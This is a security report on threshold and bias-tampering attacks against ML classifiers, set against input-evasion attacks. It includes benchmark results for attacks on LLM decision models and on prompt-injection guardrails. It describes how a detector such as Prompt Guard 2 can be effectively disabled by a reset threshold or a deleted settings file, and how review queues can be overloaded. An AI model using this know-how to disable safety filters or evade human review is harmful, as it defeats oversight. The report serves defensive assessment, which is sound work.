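# Attacks on the decision threshold of machine-learning classifiers

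## How a classifier turns a score into a decision

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories using a rule it has learned from examples. Spam filters, malware scanners and intrusion alarms are classifiers with two categories, harmless and harmful, and most of them work in two steps. First, the program computes a number for the input, called its score. In this report, a higher score means the input looks more suspicious. The program then compares the score with a set value, the decision threshold, and flags the input if the score is above it.

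Most research on attacking classifiers studies attackers who change the input until its score drops, as when a spammer misspells the words that give a message away. An attacker can also change the decisions on unaltered inputs by changing the threshold or the scoring function. The threshold is a stored number that someone chose from data and that can be modified, and the scoring function is learned from training data that outsiders often help supply. This report calls changing the threshold or an equivalent parameter a "threshold attack", and changing the scoring function a "boundary-shifting attack".

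### One filter, many operating points

In an invented example, a spam filter handles 10,000 messages a day, 1,000 of them spam. Harmless messages have scores scattered around 0 and spam has scores around 3, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Real scores are messier. The two curves overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, and the miss rate is the share of spam that it lets through. Together, the two rates make up the operating point.

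| Threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Harmless messages blocked per day | Spam delivered per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 1,428 | 23 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 205 | 159 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 12 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 84.1% | fewer than 1 | 841 |

Raising the threshold cannot add a false alarm or remove a miss, because it can only move messages from the junk folder to the inbox. If the threshold rises from 2 to 3, only messages that score between 2 and 3 are affected. A spam message that scores 2.6, for example, would now go to the inbox.

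The decision boundary is the set of all inputs whose score equals the threshold. If each message is a point in a space with one dimension per feature (say, one per word), the boundary is a surface in that space, and it moves when either the threshold or the scoring function changes. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) points out that a defender can easily thwart a disguised input that only just crosses the boundary, since a slight adjustment of the threshold causes it to be classified as malicious again. An attacker who controls the threshold can move it in the opposite direction to let malicious inputs through.

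### The ROC curve and the choice of threshold

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every operating point by plotting the true-positive rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The example filter catches 50% of spam at a false-positive rate of 0.13%, 84% at 2.3%, and 98% at 15.9%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing, 1 for perfect separation, and 0.983 for the example filter.

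The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it cannot reveal a threshold attack. If someone moves the example filter's threshold from 2 to 4, daily spam deliveries rise from 159 to 841 while the AUC stays at 0.983, because the filter is now operating at a different point on the same curve. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the AUC with accuracy, precision and recall among the standard metrics that usually expose poisoning of a whole model. Some of these metrics reveal a threshold attack much more clearly than others. In the example, recall, the share of spam that the filter catches, drops from 84% to 16%. Accuracy drops only from 96.4% to 91.6%, because nine messages in ten are harmless and the filter now passes practically all of them.

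Which threshold is best depends on what the errors cost and on how common spam is. Suppose a message has probability $p$ of being spam. Delivering it has an expected cost of $p \cdot C_{\text{miss}}$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p) \cdot C_{\text{false alarm}}$, so blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

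If losing a real message is ten times as bad as seeing a spam message, the filter should block only above a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. The base rate, meaning the share $\pi$ of all messages that are spam, comes in through $p$. By Bayes' rule the odds that a message is spam equal the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio of its score. For the two bell curves above, this gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 3s - 4.5 + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

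where $s$ is the score. Solving for the score at which the two expected costs are equal gives the best threshold:

$$s^* = 1.5 + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}}{\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If false alarms and misses are equally bad and half the mail is spam, the best threshold is 1.5. With 10% spam it rises to 2.2, and if a false alarm is also ten times as bad as a miss, it rises to 3.0. If a miss is instead ten times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be for a scanner that looks for malware in attachments, the threshold at 10% falls back to about 1.5. The same scoring function can therefore properly run at 1.5 in one office and 3.0 in another, so someone who finds 3.0 in a settings file cannot tell from the number alone whether an administrator or an intruder put it there.

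Many detector operators skip the cost calculation. They pick a tolerable false-positive rate and use a calibration set, a batch of held-out examples, to find the matching threshold. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which describes a detector for maliciously altered inputs, gives an exact version of the rule. The operator scores $n$ harmless examples, sorts the scores from low to high, and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the target false-positive rate. With 999 examples and a target of 1%, that is the 990th score, so the threshold depends on a handful of examples near the top of the list. The rule keeps the false-positive rate at or below the target on average over possible calibration sets, provided that future harmless inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples. With fewer than 99 examples and a 1% target, the rule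 gives an infinite threshold, and the detector flags nothing.

### The output bias

Changing the threshold does not require access to the threshold. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a learned weight, adds up the results, and then adds one further learned number, the output bias:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b.$$

The classifier flags the input when its score $z$ exceeds the threshold $t$. This happens when the weighted sum of the features is greater than $t - b$, where $b$ is the bias, so subtracting 2 from the bias produces the same decisions as adding 2 to the threshold. The last layer of a neural network has the same form, but it uses the outputs of the previous layer instead of the raw features.

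Networks usually convert $z$ into a probability with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and compare that with a cutoff such as 0.5. Because the logistic function always rises with $z$, a cutoff on the probability is equivalent to a cutoff on $z$. A probability cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to 0 on $z$, and a cutoff of 10/11 corresponds to $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Lowering the bias by 2.3 and leaving the cutoff at 0.5 therefore has the same effect on decisions as raising the cutoff to 0.91. Some two-class networks have one output for each class and pick the class with the larger output. In these networks, only the difference between the two biases affects the decision, and it acts as the single bias does. With three or more classes, no single threshold can reproduce the effect of changing a bias, because raising one class's bias favours it over every other class while leaving the order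 of the others unchanged.

The log-odds formula for the spam filter is a linear classifier with a weight of 3 and a bias of $-4.5 + \ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$, so the bias includes the filter's stored estimate of how common spam is. Subtracting 6 from the bias moves the effective threshold from 2 to 4, which has the same effect as dividing the estimated odds of spam by about 400. Unlike tampering with the threshold, tampering with the bias shifts every score that the system logs.

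### Where these attacks fall in the standard taxonomies

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes, and later work has kept much of its vocabulary. The first axis is influence. A causative attack uses control over training data, while an exploratory attack exploits a classifier's errors without affecting its training. The second axis is the security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs through as misses, while an availability attack denies service, usually by making the classifier block harmless inputs. The third axis separates targeted attacks, which concern a particular input, from indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class of inputs.

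Their examples involve a spam filter. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to advertise watches begins by sending innocuous messages that contain the advertisement's words in a different order. If the filter only counts words and retrains on these messages, it learns to let the advertisement through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer mixes ordinary words into obvious spam, and after retraining the filter blocks ordinary mail. In the more familiar exploratory integrity attack, the spammer replaces suspicious words with synonyms.

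On the second axis, raising the threshold is an integrity attack and lowering it is an availability attack. A threshold attack can be targeted rather than indiscriminate, even though one threshold applies to everybody's mail, because an attacker with a single message to deliver can raise the threshold just past that message's score and disturb little else. Threshold attacks are harder to place on the influence axis. Overwriting a stored bias does not touch the training data, so it is not causative by the definition, but calling it exploratory would be odd because it changes the classifier itself. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) restates the influence axis in terms of whether the attack undermines the learning algorithm, and adds privacy violations to the second axis, but direct tampering with a finished model still has no natural place.

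The current NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, comes closer. Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" for altering inputs at deployment, "data poisoning" for inserting or modifying training data, and "model poisoning" for attacks that rely on control of the model's parameters. In their glossary, they limit poisoning to the training stage, but they also describe model poisoning as directly modifying the trained model, which would include tampering with its bias. They leave attacks on the platform that hosts a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies.

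| What the attacker does | Barreno and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites an input to lower its score | Exploratory | Evasion |
| Puts false data into the training set | Causative | Data poisoning |
| Puts false data into the calibration set | Causative, if choosing the threshold counts as training | Data poisoning, on the same condition |
| Alters the stored bias after training | No clear place | Model poisoning in the main text, excluded by the glossary |
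| Edits the threshold in a settings file | No clear place | Probably ordinary cybersecurity |

"Integrity" and "availability" have also shifted in meaning. For Vassilev and colleagues, an integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants, while availability poisoning typically degrades the model's performance on all inputs. Their examples of availability poisoning include an attack that makes detectors in industrial plants miss real intrusions. Under the 2010 scheme, this is an integrity attack because it causes misses. The error rate that rose is therefore a better basis than the label for comparing studies from the two traditions.

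### Names that mislead

The literature has no settled name for threshold attacks, and the NIST glossary has no entry for "threshold". Evidence has to come from several neighbouring fields: data poisoning, fault injection (the deliberate corruption of bits in a device's memory), anomaly detection, and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible labels with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. It is especially relevant because that guarantee depends on a threshold computed from calibration scores. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) calls an attack on the calibration data "calibration poisoning". *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the term "feature poisoning" for an attack that perturbs calibration examples to raise the threshold as far as possible. In that paper, higher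 scores mean more plausible labels, so raising the threshold makes the method reject correct ones.

Other studies assume that the attacker cannot change the threshold. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) studies a detector whose alarm threshold is set at the 95th percentile of validation scores. The attacker can falsify readings from some of the sources but cannot change the model's parameters or the threshold. Such results measure how well a detector resists false inputs while its threshold stays fixed.

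Two published attacks change a model's inputs and leave its decision boundary and threshold fixed, although their names may suggest otherwise. The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, which can be random noise. It takes random steps along the decision boundary, keeping a step only if the model still errs, and gradually moves towards the image that the attacker wants to disguise. The attacker needs to see only the model's final decisions. Because the attack leaves the boundary fixed, Vassilev and colleagues classify it as evasion. The later method in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also perturbs inputs.

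Kotyan and Vargas (2019) describe a "Threshold Attack" in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*. Their threshold is a cap on how far the attacker may change any one value in an image. Raising it gives the attacker more room but doesn't change the classifier's decision rule. In a preliminary test on 100 images, the better of their two search methods fooled a standard image-recognition network 33% of the time with a cap of 1 and 83% with a cap of 10.

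## How moving the threshold differs from changing the input

With a linear classifier, an attacker can get the same decisions by moving the threshold or by altering the inputs, and a short calculation shows how large a change in the inputs matches a given change in the threshold. This equivalence does not hold for most classifiers in use. Even where it does, the two attacks need different access, affect different people and call for different defences.

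### The exchange rate for a linear classifier

Take a linear classifier that flags an input $x$ when $w \cdot x + b > 0$, where $w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the features and $b$ is the output bias. Lowering the bias by $d$, which has the same effect as raising the threshold by $d$, changes the rule to

$$w \cdot x + b - d > 0.$$

Now suppose the attacker leaves the bias alone and alters the input. The score falls fastest when the input moves directly against the weights, in the direction $-w/\|w\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). A move of length $r$ in that direction gives the score

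$$w \cdot \left(x - r\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right) + b = w \cdot x + b - r\|w\|,$$

because $w \cdot w = \|w\|^2$. The two scores agree when $r = d/\|w\|$. Lowering the bias by $d$ therefore decides every input as if someone had moved it a distance $d/\|w\|$ against the weights, and no shorter move would lower the score by as much.

For a classifier with 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1, $\|w\|$ is about 3.16, so lowering the bias by 1.67 is equivalent to moving every input by a distance of 0.53. Spread evenly over all the features, that move changes each one by only 0.0167. For the same reason, faint changes to every pixel of an image can move it across a decision boundary.

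Changing a classifier's bias is equivalent to changing every input, including inputs from people unconnected to the attacker. To get the same effect by altering inputs, a spammer would have to edit all the mail the filter receives, including harmless messages, but in practice spammers can edit only their own.

### Where the equivalence ends

The formula relies on the weights being the same for every input. In a nonlinear classifier such as a neural network, the gradient of the score, $\nabla s(x)$, replaces $w$ and varies with the input. Lowering the score by $d$ then corresponds to moving the input by roughly $d/\|\nabla s(x)\|$, and this estimate holds only while $d$ is small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate.

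DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, gets around the curvature by repeating the linear calculation. At each point it takes the step

$$-\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the score measured from the boundary. The step has length $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which is the linear exchange rate with the local gradient put in. If the classifier really were linear, one step would reach the boundary. On real networks, according to *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025), the attack typically needs fewer than ten.

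Curvature also changes which inputs an attacker reaches first. A bias change flips the inputs whose scores lie close to the threshold, while a small input change flips the inputs that lie close to the boundary in input space. For a linear classifier these are the same inputs. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured how well the two orderings agree in 32 image classifiers trained to resist altered inputs. Computing the exact distance to the boundary is intractable for deep networks, so they estimated it for 10,000 test images with the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and compared it with the score margin, the gap between the two largest outputs. The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was at least 0.68 for 30 of the 32 networks. On those 30, the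 two attacks would reach broadly the same inputs first, but on the other two they would often reach different ones. The result doesn't apply to networks without such training, where practically every image lies close to a boundary and the ordering of distances means little.

Having several classes complicates things further, because each pair of classes has its own boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues give the distance to each one, measured in the space of features that feed the last layer:

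$$\frac{f_i - f_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|},$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the outputs for classes $i$ and $j$, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their weight vectors. Lowering the bias of class $i$ by $d$ moves its boundary with class $j$ by $d/\|w_i - w_j\|$. That distance differs from one rival class to the next.

An attacker who lowers the bias of one class sends each affected input to its second-highest-scoring class. To get one particular wrong label, the attacker would have to raise that label's bias, which also draws in inputs from every other class. An attacker who alters inputs can choose a wrong label for each input. The multi-class version of DeepFool, reproduced in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025), divides each rival class's score gap by the length of the corresponding gradient difference and moves the input toward the boundary with the smallest result. A targeted variant could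 move it toward any other boundary instead.

Finally, many of the changes the formula allows cannot be made to a real input. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* gives the example of malicious PDF files, from which an attacker cannot feasibly remove content. Adding content is possible but may change several features at once. Suppose a scanner counts suspicious elements and gives each count a positive weight. An attacker who can only add elements can lower the score only if some other elements have negative weights. Lowering the bias reduces the score either way. The scanner then scores the file as if it had a combination of feature values that no working PDF could have.

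### An example with two bell curves

Suppose a malware scanner's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 for harmless files and another with a mean of 4 for harmful files, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scanner checks 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful files a day. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33 to get a false-positive rate of 1%, which leaves a miss rate of 4.7%. The table compares this starting point with two attacks that each let half the malware through. In the first, the attacker raises the threshold to 4.0. In the second, malware authors alter all 1,000 harmful files so that each scores 1.67 lower.

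| | Threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Harmful files passed | Harmless files blocked | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 2.33 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 47 | 89 | 0.998 |
| Threshold raised | 4.0 | 0.003% | 50% | 500 | fewer than 1 | 0.998 |
| Harmful files altered | 2.33 | 1.0% | 50% | 500 | 89 | 0.950 |

Both attacks produce the same miss rate, but most of their other effects differ. Raising the threshold almost eliminates false alarms, so users may well think the scanner has improved. The AUC stays at 0.998 because no score has changed. Altering the harmful files doesn't change the number of false alarms, but it lowers the AUC to 0.950 because those files now look more like harmless ones. The daily number of flagged files, which an operator can count without knowing which files are harmful, falls from 1,042 to 500 when the threshold is raised and to 589 when the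 files are altered.

Moving the threshold also takes much less work, since the attacker changes only one number. An attacker who changes the input could skip the files that already pass and those that score above 4, but would still have to alter about 450 files a day, lowering their scores by 1.0 on average. This assumes that the malware authors know every file's score and are all working together. After a threshold change, the scanner also passes malware from authors who have never heard of the attacker.

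A real detector can depend even more on its threshold than this one. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that detects instructions smuggled into the text a language model reads. They used a threshold of 0.5 for other systems, but at that setting Prompt Guard 2 would have flagged none of the cases with smuggled instructions, whose median score was 0.002. They therefore set its threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on clean cases, and the larger of its two versions then caught 64% of the cases with smuggled instructions. The false-positive rate was 4 to 5% rather than the intended 1%, because many clean cases had the same score. Someone who reset the threshold of such a deployment to 0.5 would in effect switch the detector off, using a value that looks ordinary.

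### What each attack requires and leaves behind

| | Moving the threshold | Changing the input |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Write access to the threshold or bias, or influence over the data that sets it | Ability to submit inputs, usually with some knowledge of the classifier or many queries |
| Decisions affected | Every input that scores between the old and new thresholds, whoever sent it | Only the inputs that the attacker alters |
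| Collateral errors | One error rate rises and the other falls, for all users | None on other people's inputs while the classifier stays fixed |
| Persistence | Lasts until someone restores the setting or recalibrates | Ends with the altered input, so the attacker must repeat it |
| Visibility | Inputs look normal, but known inputs get different decisions and the share flagged changes | Known inputs get the same decisions as before, but altered inputs may carry traces |
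| Relevant defences | Access control, integrity checks, reference inputs | Robust training, input certificates, detectors for altered inputs, retuning the threshold |

The access an attacker needs depends on the system. Attackers who can write to a model or its settings can change the threshold directly. Others may be able to shift it just by supplying data, if the operator calibrates the threshold on data from outside sources.

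An input attacker can sometimes reuse one change across many items. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, describes universal perturbations, single changes that cause errors on arbitrary inputs. Attackers targeting spelling devices that read a user's brain signals prepared tiny signal templates in advance, and adding one made the device output whatever character they chose. For a linear classifier, the vector $-d\,w/\|w\|^2$ from the derivation above is also a universal change, since it lowers every score by $d$. Reusing a change avoids most of the computation, but the attacker still has to get it into each input.

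An attack that changes the input can lead the defender to move the threshold. Battista Biggio and colleagues mention this remedy in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* for evasion that only just crosses the boundary. In the scanner example, suppose malware authors lower the scores of their files to 2.3, just under the threshold of 2.33. If the operator lowers the threshold to 2.2, the scanner catches all of these files again but raises 125 false alarms a day instead of 89.

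Biggio and colleagues conclude that a sensible attacker should not stop at the boundary. Their attack pushes the score as low as it will go while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ of the original:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

where $x^0$ is the original input, $g$ is the score and $d$ measures the size of the change. An attacker without access to the classifier can train a substitute on similar data and minimise the substitute's score instead. They also found that simply following the score downhill can end in regions with no real data, where the score is unreliable, so they added a term that pulls the altered input towards known legitimate examples.

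If the attack lowers the malware's scores until they are centered on 0, like those of the harmless files, a small adjustment no longer helps. To flag half of the altered files, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0, which would also block half of the harmless files. How much retuning helps therefore depends on how far below the original threshold the attacker can push the malware's scores.

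### Why resistance to altered inputs does not help

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter the classifier's decision. One way of getting such a proof uses the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) covers ten years of work on networks built around this idea. If an input has score $s$ and the threshold is $t$, a change of size $r$ can shift the score by at most $Lr$, so the decision holds for every change smaller than

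$$\frac{|s - t|}{L}.$$

This formula takes the threshold as given. Suppose that $L = 1$ and a harmful file scores 4.2. With the threshold at 2.33, the scanner flags the file and the certificate covers changes of up to 1.87. If an attacker raises the threshold to 4.0, the scanner still flags the file, but the certificate covers only changes of up to 0.2. At a threshold of 5.0, the file passes as harmless. The proof is still correct, but it now guarantees that changes of up to 0.8 won't cause the scanner to flag the file.

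If the attacker sets the threshold above every possible score, the scanner flags nothing, and no change to an input can alter its decision. The scanner is then useless, but it meets the definition of perfect robustness to altered inputs, so it would pass a test that only checks whether decisions stay the same when inputs change.

Formally verifying a robustness certifier doesn't protect against a changed threshold. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that attackers could exploit flaws in earlier certification programs, then wrote one and formally verified its code. The verified program's certificates are trustworthy for the network and decision rule it receives, but if someone has altered the threshold beforehand, it certifies the altered rule.

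*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) states, "Every robustness notion in the verification literature perturbs the input," and treats corrupted parameters as a separate question. It notes that a network may store a parameter once and use it in many places, so a single fault corrupts every use. An output bias, for example, is used in every decision. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) studies the smallest change to a network's weights that flips a decision, as a counterpart to the smallest change to the input. For the bias of a two-class classifier, the smallest change that flips the decision on an input is the gap $|s-t|$ between its score and the threshold. The same change flips the decision on every input with a smaller gap on the same side of the threshold.

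Defenders can reasonably assume a limit on the size of input changes, because altered malware still has to run and an altered advertisement still has to sell something. A threshold stored in a settings file has no such limit, and someone with write access can set it to 400 as easily as 4. Training that pushes the scores of harmless and harmful inputs further apart forces an attacker to move the threshold further, which may make the tampering easier to notice, but it doesn't make the tampering any harder.

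### Input changes aimed at a confidence threshold

Some systems have a second threshold, for confidence, which an attacker can exploit without changing it. The system picks an answer and acts automatically if its confidence in that answer, whether "harmful" or "harmless", reaches the threshold. Otherwise, it sends the case to a person. An attacker can alter an input so that the answer stays correct but the confidence falls below the threshold. In this report's terms, this is an input-perturbation attack because the threshold stays fixed, but the result for the altered input is the same as if someone had raised the threshold.

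*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) is the first dedicated study of attacks that change a model's confidence without changing its predicted label. It describes four forms: underconfidence attacks lower the confidence, overconfidence attacks raise it, maximum miscalibration attacks lower it on correct answers and raise it on wrong ones, and random confidence attacks push it towards a randomly chosen value.

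The attacks were tested on two kinds of image classifier and three image collections, including one of German traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories, the underconfidence attack cut the average confidence of a ResNet-50 network from 0.916 to 0.465 without changing any predicted label. The attack used only the model's outputs and needed an average of 74 queries per image. On the traffic signs, average confidence fell from 0.980 to 0.591. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have accepted most of the original images and rejected a large share of the altered ones, but a check of the model's accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

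Obadinma and colleagues give a theoretical ceiling for the maximum miscalibration attack, measured in expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model with $K$ classes has accuracy $q$. In the worst case, its wrong answers, a share $1-q$ of the total, have a confidence of 1 and add $1-q$ to the error. Its right answers have the lowest confidence a winning class can have, $1/K$, and add $q(1 - 1/K)$. The ceiling is therefore $1 - q/K$, or 0.991 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Within the allowed number of rounds, the attack raised the error from 0.052 to 0.606.

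Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. Starting from images on which the same ResNet-50 was about 90% confident, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. On a vision transformer, it needed 20 and 884. An attacker can therefore send cases to human reviewers more easily than keep cases away from them.

The attacks were also harder to detect than ordinary evasion. One detector separated CIFAR-100 images altered by ordinary evasion from clean ones with an AUC of 1.00, but its AUC was only 0.71 against the underconfidence version of the same attack. Obadinma and colleagues designed two defences for these attacks, and one of them, compression scaling, did best overall of all those tested. It maps low confidences onto a higher and narrower range, and on CIFAR-100 it kept the calibration error to 0.218 after a maximum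 miscalibration attack. But in a system with a confidence threshold, raising low confidences has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for every input, so some wrong answers that a person would have checked go through automatically.

Tests from autumn 2026 applied such thresholds to decision models, which are language models that choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. The best-known decision model is Jev, from TypeSafe AI. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who writes part of the input, such as a support ticket. The attacker may want either to make the service act on a wrong decision or to lower the confidence of correct answers, so that people have to handle cases the service would normally settle itself.

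Hu and colleagues' benchmark has 862 questions and twelve attack methods, most of which use another language model to propose edits and refine them according to Jev's responses. If an edit changes the correct answer, a changed decision may not be a mistake, so automated reviewers discarded such edits and kept 5,586 of 7,802. The attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, while only 0.17% of answers were wrong when the unaltered requests were repeated. The 46.3% figure depends on the reviewers' judgement, which agreed only moderately with a separate set of labels. Counting every discarded edit as a failed attack lowers the figure to 32.3%, still far above the error rate for repeated requests.

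A simulated service then acted on any answer with a confidence of at least 0.8. Of the answers that were correct and confident to begin with, 99.4% stayed above the threshold without an attack. Under attack only 58.7% did, so 41.3% would have gone to a person. Of the answers that still passed, 23.5% were wrong, so 13.8% of the attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the share of wrong answers among those that passed to 7.9%, but the service then handled only 37.7% of the attacked requests without human help.

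Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day and an attacker sends 500 of them. If the benchmark's rates held, the reviewers would get about 264 cases a day instead of 60. An attacker who could raise the threshold itself would also divert legitimate users' requests to the reviewers.

In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attacker can force a particular wrong answer. They attacked 240 records from 16 tasks, such as routing complaints and sorting contract clauses, once for each possible wrong answer. This gave 990 attacks on each of seven decision models. The attacker could only append text to one field and see the resulting probabilities, with a limit of 256 queries per attack. When the model's original decision was correct, the attacks succeeded in 31.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the model.

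A confidence threshold of 0.85 stopped most of the forced answers on some models and very few on others. On four of the seven models, including both versions of Jev, the attacker could turn between 0.3% and 4.9% of confident decisions into confident wrong answers. The share was about 20% on two more, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, and nearly 90% on GLiNER2.5, a compact classifier that typically gave the forced answer a probability of 0.99. The search stopped as soon as it had forced the chosen answer, so an attacker who kept searching for higher confidence might get more through.

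Birur and colleagues report that even the attacks that failed to force the chosen answer pushed between 66% and 91% of the confident decisions they targeted below 0.85, which sent them to human review. An attacker who cannot get a fraudulent claim approved can therefore still overload the reviewers, and a stricter threshold makes this easier.

These results do not give a single failure rate for Jev. Hu and colleagues found more wrong automatic actions than Birur and colleagues did, but they used different questions and a different kind of search. The two groups also applied their thresholds to different quantities. Birur and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.85 to the largest probability, $p_{\max}$, while Hu and colleagues applied theirs to Jev's confidence, which is $(n\,p_{\max} - 1)/(n-1)$ for a choice among $n$ options. A confidence of 0.8 requires a largest probability of 0.9 with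 two options and 0.85 with four.

Li and colleagues found a much weaker effect on review queues. They added one fixed sentence to harmless requests and measured how many the models refused to pass. On three models from the GLM family, the share rose from 9–12% to 19–31%, but on Jev and two GPT models it stayed within the usual variation between runs. A fixed sentence is a much weaker attack than a search that responds to the model's probabilities, so this result doesn't contradict the other two. It does suggest that flooding Jev's reviewers takes some effort, but in the tests by Birur and colleagues, a successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, and cost at most about two cents.

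*VisualJevBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to images. The attacker can change only the image, not the question or the criteria for answering it. The design includes both manipulations tailored to single images and universal ones, which the attacker develops on training images and reuses on new ones.

How well confidence predicts the difficulty of attacking an input varies by model. On Jev, Birur and colleagues succeeded in 62% of attacks on the closest decisions and 21% of attacks on the most clear-cut ones. On gpt-6-luna, the rate was between 84% and 92% however clear-cut the decision was. Moving a threshold always flips the closest decisions first, but on a model like gpt-6-luna, an attacker who alters inputs can flip confident decisions about as easily as close ones.

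Hu and colleagues also attacked a working filter, the Jev guardrail of the open-source proxy Agentgateway, which rejects a message if its risk score reaches 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. They altered a message that the filter had rejected with a score of 2.5. The altered version scored about 1.8 and passed in all three trials. Biggio and colleagues had this kind of narrow crossing in mind. A threshold of 1.5 would have blocked the altered message, but it would presumably have blocked more harmless messages too.

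An attacker can get the threshold lowered without having access to it by flooding the review queue, which tempts the operator to let the service act on less confident answers. On the four models where the threshold of 0.85 worked well, the median probability assigned to a forced wrong answer was between 0.61 and 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would let more than half of those answers through.

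## Finding where the threshold is set and who can change it

Assessing a deployed classifier starts with a list of everything that sets its threshold, including people. An operator who lowers the threshold to clear a backlog of reviews belongs on that list, although a diagram of the system probably won't show the operator's role. The easiest way to make the list is to trace a single decision backwards.

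### Tracing one decision

Suppose the malware scanner described above has blocked an attachment because its score of 2.6 exceeded the threshold in a settings file, 2.33. A monthly job had calculated that threshold from the scores of 999 harmless files in a folder of attachments that customers had released from quarantine. Customers who release files therefore help to set the threshold without seeing the settings file, and so does an outsider who persuades them to release one.

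The assessor also needs to trace where the score comes from, as with the threshold. The score includes an output bias from the model file, and some models also rescale each input using the average and spread of the batch they process it with. At each step, the assessor asks what produced the number, which data went into it, and who can alter or add to that data. If a person typed the number in, the assessor also asks what that person was looking at when they chose it.

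The inventory should also include the program's default threshold. For example, 0.5 is far too high for Prompt Guard 2. If a program using that detector falls back to 0.5 when its settings file is missing, an attacker can effectively disable the detector by deleting the file.

The table lists the minimum access each route requires. Write access lets someone change what the system stores, and append access lets them add data but not change what is already there.

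| What fixes the cut-off | Least access needed | What the attacker must know | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in a settings file | Write access to the file or an administrator's account | Which setting it is and which direction lets inputs through | When the program next reads the file |
| Output bias | Write access to the model file, or physical or shared-hardware access that can corrupt memory | Where the bias is stored and its sign | At the next model load, or at once for a memory fault |
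| Quantile of calibration scores | Append access to the calibration set | Roughly which inputs score high or low | At the next recalibration |
| Online update rule | Influence over feedback, such as user reports | Which feedback counts and how far each report moves the threshold | Gradually, with each update |
| Model of normal traffic | Ability to send traffic that the system learns from | What the system treats as normal and when it retrains | After one or more retraining rounds |
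| Batch statistics | Ability to place inputs in the same batch as the target | How the system forms batches | Within the same batch |
| A person who tunes the threshold | Ability to cause alarms, complaints or backlogs that the person sees | What the person reacts to | At the next review |

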